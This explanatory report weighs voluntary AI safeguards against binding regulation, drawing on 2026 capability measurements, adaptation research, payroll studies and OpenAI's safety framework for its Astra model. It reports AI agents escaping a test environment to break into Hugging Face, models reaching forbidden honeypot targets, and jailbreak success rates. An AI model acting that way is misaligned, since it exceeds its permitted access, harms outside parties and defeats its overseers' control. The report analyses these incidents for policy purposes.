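# Whether voluntary guardrails or binding regulation can give society time to adapt to rapidly advancing AI

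## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In late 2026, the best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Models like it write software, do advanced mathematics and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Schools, employers, hospitals and governments will need time to adjust to them, and people disagree about whether voluntary guardrails or binding regulation can provide that time.

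*Voluntary guardrails* are safeguards that a developer chooses to adopt in how it trains, tests, releases or monitors a model, with no legal penalty for dropping them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, relies on developers choosing to submit them. In September 2026 a legal briefing on Mondaq reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with a major model. The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month is also voluntary. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

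*Binding regulation* means rules that a public authority can enforce with fines, orders or exclusion from the market. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest example. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models. For example, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

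*Societal adaptation* means changes outside the AI model that reduce the harm done by a given level of AI capability. For example, if cheap software can imitate anyone's voice, a bank can adapt by no longer accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity. Fraudsters then can't fool the bank by imitating a customer's voice, even though the software is as capable as before.

### Who decides, what they control, and how fast AI improves

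The debate over regulation and self-regulation involves three questions that people often treat as one: whether a company or a state decides; whether the decision covers training, release or use; and how fast new capabilities arrive. Answering one of these does little to answer the others.

OpenAI's summer pause slowed development even though no law required it. A binding law, on the other hand, could leave the pace of development unchanged. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how AI speeds up its own research, OpenAI argues that AI labs should be legally required to publish signs of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI. Even if a legislature backed that requirement with heavy fines, every lab could still train its next model on schedule. Governments may also decide against slowing down. US Treasury Secretary Scott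 Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The distinction between training and release matters because a company can use a model it hasn't released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up came from unreleased models that only the company could use. A rule about release would have kept such models away from criminals but would not have affected the research they accelerate. A rule about use, such as one requiring a doctor to confirm any diagnosis an AI makes, would have affected neither criminals' access to the models nor the research.

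### The main positions

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks safeguards designed by the industry itself protect the public best. In a paper that City Journal endorses, he argues that legislatures move slowly and that the technical definitions in a statute go out of date. Companies also have a selfish reason to behave, since convincing self-regulation keeps outside regulation away, though that reason is only as strong as the threat of outside regulation. In the magazine's own version of the idea, which is not entirely voluntary, Congress would grant enforcement powers to an industry-designed body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American securities firms under federal oversight.

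Others expect voluntary promises to fail without enforcement. Philippe Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that a company that sets itself a stricter standard falls behind its rivals, so voluntary limits reward companies that ignore them. He applies the same reasoning to countries and concludes that only a global, verified agreement will hold. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, also doubts the companies' sincerity. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

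Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees the speed of AI development itself as the danger. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month, and in November Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would commit to not crossing. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that these limits would lift once researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some agreed standard. Laboratories could meet that standard while employers and hospitals were no readier than before, so a slowdown that gives AI researchers enough time may not give the rest of society enough.

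A fourth camp holds that society adapts by using a technology, and that early rules do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a well-known statement of this view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take up even powerful inventions slowly, which leaves room to adjust, and that restricting who may build AI would make society more brittle. Another worry is that rules could weaken competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies lobbying for new rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law could look like "moat digging", or creating barriers to keep smaller rivals out.

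These camps overlap. Fauchet wants both enforcement and a pace that lets workers retrain, and Amodei's proposal for a slower pace relies partly on outside evaluators checking whether companies keep their commitments.

### How fast is AI improving?

How much this disagreement matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. Several measures of that speed give different results, and the differences are informative.

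The most quoted is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the time *t* that a human expert needs:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that it means the AI works unattended for two hours.

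In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023, at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and at 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 from that November. The horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. (METR corrected an error in its method that March, so the individual values are approximate.)

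Recent values are much less certain, because finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. The January suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

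Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 tested how far METR's time horizons can be trusted. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through the easier range between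 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years required relatively little improvement in ability.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review coverage. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, its staff considered none of them useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

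A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles it, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The scale is arbitrary, and the uncertainty is large compared with the yearly gain. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to almost half a year of progress. The index is better for showing a trend over years than for ranking models with similar scores. Epoch AI also cautions, in a study of several metrics, that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming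 and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training.

Both measures cover mostly models that the public can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked beyond those models. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research, but stressed its uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the result as a sign that fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. His reading extrapolates from a doubling observed at one company, over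 one year, on well-specified tasks. The result does seem to support the more modest conclusion that public measures can miss a change of speed inside a laboratory.

A third measure, success at real work, looks quite different. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The figures also depend on which tasks staff give the agents, and OpenAI warns, according to iXBT, that this mix may have changed as the models improved.

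In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam applies a stricter test to such data by estimating how long a real task can be if the AI is to succeed 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from how task length is defined. METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. Even so, a gap of three or four times would remain.

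Which of these speeds matters depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, so defenders of old software should probably plan for progress about as fast as that seen on benchmarks. Replacing an office worker takes judgment, context and reliability, so the slower figures from real work are a better guide. Someone worried about cyberattacks and someone worried about jobs can look at the same models and reasonably disagree about how long society has to adapt.

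### Time available and time needed

Society can adapt in time only if its institutions prepare before a capability reaches enough people, or enough powerful systems, to do serious harm. Any proposal, voluntary or binding, can be judged by whether it delays that point or helps institutions prepare faster.

A pause in training can lengthen the time society has to adapt, provided that rivals do not use it to catch up. Helping hospitals replace vulnerable software shortens the time society needs, and it works even if no AI company changes its plans. A duty to publish safety reports does neither by itself, even with heavy fines. It shortens the time needed only when someone outside the company reads the reports and acts on them. The size of these effects also matters, because frontier models are improving quickly. At METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, the length of task they can manage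 grows about sevenfold in a year, so a safeguard that takes a year to put in place has to suit models much more capable than those that prompted it.

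## How does a society adapt to a new AI capability, and how long does it take?

A new AI capability causes harm only after several other events, and people outside the AI companies can intervene at most of those points. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence and groups possible responses by the point at which they act. Each response falls to a specific person or institution, such as a company's security staff or a court, so the framework also helps show which parts of adaptation take time.

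### From a capability to its impact

In one account, a developer first builds a capability, which then diffuses, meaning that more people get access to it. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. That use produces an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, economic losses or damage to national security.

One of the paper's examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that writes convincing prose, and a criminal uses it to mass-produce such messages and send them to the employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and gives the criminal access to the company's files. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

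The developer could interrupt this process early by training the model to refuse such requests or cutting off customers who misuse it. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying. Adaptation instead acts on the later steps in the process.

*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could keep its employees' names and contact details private, so that the criminal doesn't know whom to write to. The threat of prison is also a form of avoidance because it discourages the crime beforehand, even though the punishment comes afterwards.

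*Defence* reduces the chance that the messages succeed once they arrive. The company can install software that flags suspicious emails and train its staff to recognise phishing. It can also restrict its most sensitive files to very few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

*Remedy* limits the damage once the criminal has got in. If the company has stored false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which designs to trust. Governments can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the buyer, since building a weapon often takes practical knowledge that no document contains.

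None of these measures depends on knowing whether an AI wrote the message, so they also work against models with no safeguards. The drawback is that each employer has to pay for its own anti-phishing training, whereas a developer that trains its model to refuse protects every potential victim of that model at once.

Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of measure, but expect capability-modifying ones to weaken as AI gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability has recently fallen about 40-fold a year. As more people can afford to build or run a capable model, it becomes harder to rely on them all to keep its safeguards in place.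 Safeguards also block good uses along with bad ones, since removing virology from a model's training to hinder bioterrorists also makes the model less useful to medical students.

The paper also applies the framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, without claiming that any particular measure is worthwhile. The framework fits some of these cases better than others. Several countries have rerun elections, so a government that finds strong evidence of manipulation has a drastic but tested remedy. For loss of control, the paper suggests that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. That works only if the agencies can still make and enforce such a decision, so adaptation is a weak answer to any harm that takes away the ability to respond.

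### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. People identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, implement the ones they choose, and measure whether those work to learn what risk remains. The paper defines *resilience* as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle.

Some information for assessing a model's risks is available before the model exists, because a developer's report of a very large training run signals that new capabilities may follow. Tests before release, usage statistics and incident reports provide more information later. Early notice can be valuable. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools that find software flaws were widespread.

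Choosing a response can be slow if nobody has invented a good one yet, as with cars before the airbag. But implementing a response can take longest of all, as the paper's history of smoking suggests. People widely understood that smoking was harmful for decades before societies took measures to reduce it, so more research into the danger would have saved little of that time.

The paper gives three reasons why implementation stalls. The people who have to act may not understand the risk, their institutions may lack money or technical skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. With AI, delay could also make the problem harder, because a society that waits until automation has caused mass discontent has to deal with both.

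### Can anyone measure resilience?

If some countries can adapt faster than others, it would help to know which. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to measure this with indicators, the method that disaster planners use for floods and epidemics. They group the indicators under three headings:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds.
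- *Coping capacity* covers the resources available straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as security standards, training programmes and checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, produced results that are hard to combine into one assessment. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, places Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. Yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. About 30% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The higher figure could mean that Australian firms have weak defences, attract more attacks, or are better at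 noticing them.

Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score and could not say whether Australia was ready, because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data from other countries. Their strongest findings were a few possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity.

The Australian trial also left speed largely unmeasured. Its indicators describe a country at one moment and mostly cover resources, rankings and policies. A country could score well on all of them and still take years to agree on a response. One proposed indicator, the rate at which organisations install security updates, would come closer to measuring speed, but the trial contains no figure for it.

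So far the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, but its creators would like to extend it to loss of control, emotional dependence on AI and other problems. Until someone applies it to employment, the best evidence on how workers adjust comes from labour statistics.

### How long do workers take to adjust?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, meaning how easily language models could do the tasks involved.

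The sample showed no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

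Employers produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before. Retraining schemes for people who have lost a job therefore do nothing for those who never got one. The authors suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks and complements the tacit knowledge they pick up through practice. If so, firms that stop hiring beginners today may be short of experienced staff later.

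Some adjustment is already visible. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in late 2022, so the decline in those occupations alone would have cut young workers' total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of this, and the total fell by only 1.9%. The payroll totals don't show whether the new jobs suit the people who would otherwise have entered the exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places are more likely to adapt if they lose jobs to AI.

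### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not show that AI caused the gap. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point to remote work instead. Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs that people can do from home, and beginners may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make them less attractive to hire. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened significantly once they accounted for remote work.

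Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject the AI explanation, in a response to an earlier version of the payroll study. One possible cause is the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain, but beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

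Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how young workers' employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, with the standard error as a measure of uncertainty.

| What the comparison accounts for | Relative change (percentage points) | Standard error |
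|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a small part. The pattern also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suspect the disagreement comes from the different data. The two studies also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

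Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because accounting for it halves the gap. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may have hurt graduates most, because models are best at reproducing the formal knowledge they have. In that case, controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. Payroll data can't easily separate these explanations. With all three factors included, the remaining gap is small enough relative to its standard error that it could be due to chance.

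The ADP firms may also be unusual, since they are larger than average and their workers are in more exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The ADP figure for a comparable period was 13.2 points.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was common, but did not fall in the same way where working together was common. Remote work and interest rates don't obviously explain that difference, so AI probably accounts for some of the decline, though nobody has shown how much.

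The data give only a lower limit on how long adjustment takes, because the gap was still growing more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

### The argument that slow adoption leaves time

Total employment has held up so far, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that transformative economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They expect this delay because inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt the product are separate processes, each with its own pace.

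They divide adoption into two stages. Individuals first learn to use a product, and then organisations and laws change to make the most of it. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the whole sequence with programming. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to create simple apps, and the later adaptation is extreme personalisation of software.

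Each stage has its own obstacles. Prospect describes two of the pair's examples. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds the case of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known.

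The guide also clarifies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow, not that they expect AI to stop improving, as is commonly assumed. They expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because a better model does not by itself change a hospital's procedures or a country's liability law. Their view should therefore be tested by how people and organisations use AI, rather than by whether new models break benchmark records or disappoint.

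By that test, individuals have moved fast. About half of American workers use AI, according to surveys from 2024 and 2025 that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite in their 2026 study. A 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Gandhi and colleagues, found that an average of 66% of people across 47 countries used it at least semi-regularly. In Australia, the share of small and medium-sized businesses that used AI or intended to rose from 35% to 44% in the year to April 2025, but those that only intended to use it had not yet adapted.

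User counts can also mislead, because many users have changed little. According to the guide, hardly anyone used "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, until nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI likewise described a huge gap in late 2025 between what AI could do and what most people did with it. Both observations fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the GPT-5 case also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle quickly by improving its product.

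These figures suggest that the first stage of adoption can take a few years, while reorganising firms and laws takes much longer. They can't confirm a prediction about decades, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

The young-worker gap is harder to fit into the slow account, if AI is responsible for part of it. A firm has to change its software, training and division of labour to rebuild its business around AI, but it can advertise fewer junior jobs as soon as it expects AI to do some of the work. Workers can therefore feel the effects of AI long before their employers have finished adopting it or gained much from it.

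Some harms can arise without any organisation adopting AI. AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions, emerged from individuals talking to chatbots at home. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both took most observers by surprise. Their guide concludes that institutions should prepare to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

### Attackers don't have to wait

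Slow adoption protects people only when whoever would do the harm belongs to an organisation that adopts new technology slowly. Before a hospital can use a diagnostic model, it has to test it, insure against its mistakes and persuade doctors to trust it, whereas a criminal needs only access to a model to use it for spear phishing.

Criminals also need much less reliability. A hospital can't use a system that usually fails, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may do well with one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

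1 − (1 − p)^n

If one phishing message in 200 works, an attacker who sends 500 of them has a 92% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be lower, since attempts are rarely independent. A filter that catches one message will probably catch similar ones, so the defences that Bernardi and colleagues describe are worth having.

Attackers also face obstacles. A criminal who steals files by phishing still has to find a buyer, and the buyer needs engineers who can use the files. These obstacles slow complicated crimes more than simple ones. They also differ from those that delay hospitals and air traffic controllers, so the long history of slow adoption in those fields is a poor guide to how soon criminals will use a new capability.

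Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They explain in their guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument relies on slow adoption, while the safety argument relies mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without much difficulty and without first solving alignment. For malicious use, they recommend resilience in their essay, which involves much the same defensive work that Bernardi and colleagues propose.

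Their claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, has also become harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer was involved. One could call the test a kind of deployment, since the agents were running and had tools, but deployment in that sense can cause harm before a hospital or an employer has had any chance to prepare.

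Institutions that adopt AI slowly are also slow to defend themselves against attacks that use it. The procedures that delay a hospital's use of AI for diagnosis can also delay its use of AI to detect intruders, or its repair of flawed software. Office workers may have years to adjust because their employers change slowly, but a hospital that changes slowly has less time to prepare for an attack, because attackers can start as soon as the capability is available.

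## What do voluntary guardrails consist of, and have companies kept to them?

A slow-moving hospital has more time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks if the developer of a dangerous model keeps criminals from using it. Supporters of voluntary guardrails argue that the developer is the best judge of how to do this. The developer sees what a model can do before outsiders do, and it can inspect the model's internal activity and written reasoning while the model works.

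A developer can also act quickly. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest danger level in its cybersecurity policy. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also begun monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions. A legislature would need months or years to agree on such a rule.

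Eleven days after the new controls were announced, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for engineers to move it to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Even so, a delay of weeks is short compared with the time it takes to make laws.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches, aim for more than minimising their legal risk, and follow the same practice in countries with different laws.

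The commercial argument is that customers leave a supplier whose models misbehave. A bank whose coding agent deletes its files will probably look for another agent. This pressure is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, who have no contract with the developer to cancel. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which also reached four other services according to Fortune (2026), happened during a test that served no customer.

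### From a test to a release decision

The most detailed voluntary guardrails are in *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, regards these frameworks as the core of the safety commitments that AI companies made jointly at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

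OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains the cybersecurity thresholds that the company later applied to Astra. It covers only *severe harm*, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be covered, the harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

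OpenAI says three kinds of capability meet these conditions. It defines two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
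| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploits them without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

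Many of the changes society has to adapt to are not on this list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, partly because it believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions. A gradual fall in hiring for junior jobs would not qualify either, since it is neither immediate nor beyond remedy. Even perfect compliance with the framework would therefore give young office workers no extra time to adapt.

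For the risks it does cover, the process begins with automated tests of every new frontier model. OpenAI tests a version that refuses almost nothing and gives it the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. The company treats the result as a lower bound, because people often find ways to get more out of a model later. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold, in which case human experts can investigate further.

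The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence. The test scores alone do not determine its decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on safeguards. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, and estimate how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They must consider both malicious users and a misaligned model that does harm without anyone asking. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

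The advisory group then recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the framework, outside evaluators may test the model or its safeguards only when OpenAI thinks this is warranted, and no outsider has a vote on the release.

Two provisions affect how far others can rely on the promise. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The other provision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI could therefore weaken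 its safeguards in response to another company's behaviour without breaching the framework.

### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

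In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions going to a small group of testers first. Its evidence on malicious users included a test with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

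That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51). But OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse and investigates suspicious accounts, so an attacker who gets past the refusals may still fail.

OpenAI also tested the models' own behaviour by setting up *honeypots*, which are tempting but forbidden targets, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the difference comes from the models themselves. But the company designed the honeypots around a failure it already understood, and future failures may be different.

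A strict reader could argue that, under its own rule for Critical models, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra altogether on 7 August. The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the company was still planning this revision in mid-August, after it had warned that Astra might be Critical. Smaller-scale training continued in the meantime.

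OpenAI could reply that the instruction to halt applies once a model is Critical, and that it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards existed. The framework allows both readings and has no procedure for an outsider to settle the matter, and *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark for Astra's safeguards.

The episode is still some evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did. The company had written down in advance what would count as a dangerous result, and when it got one, it told the public within a day and restricted its own work. It is less clear how much delay the framework caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because the company had paused work after the Hugging Face incident and then taken extra time over safety. Without the incident, the delay might have been shorter.

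### The promises of 2023

OpenAI's framework is one company's policy, and a company that publishes a detailed policy may be unusually careful. Wang and colleagues provide broader evidence in their study of promises that 16 companies made to the White House.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated images. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the commitments.

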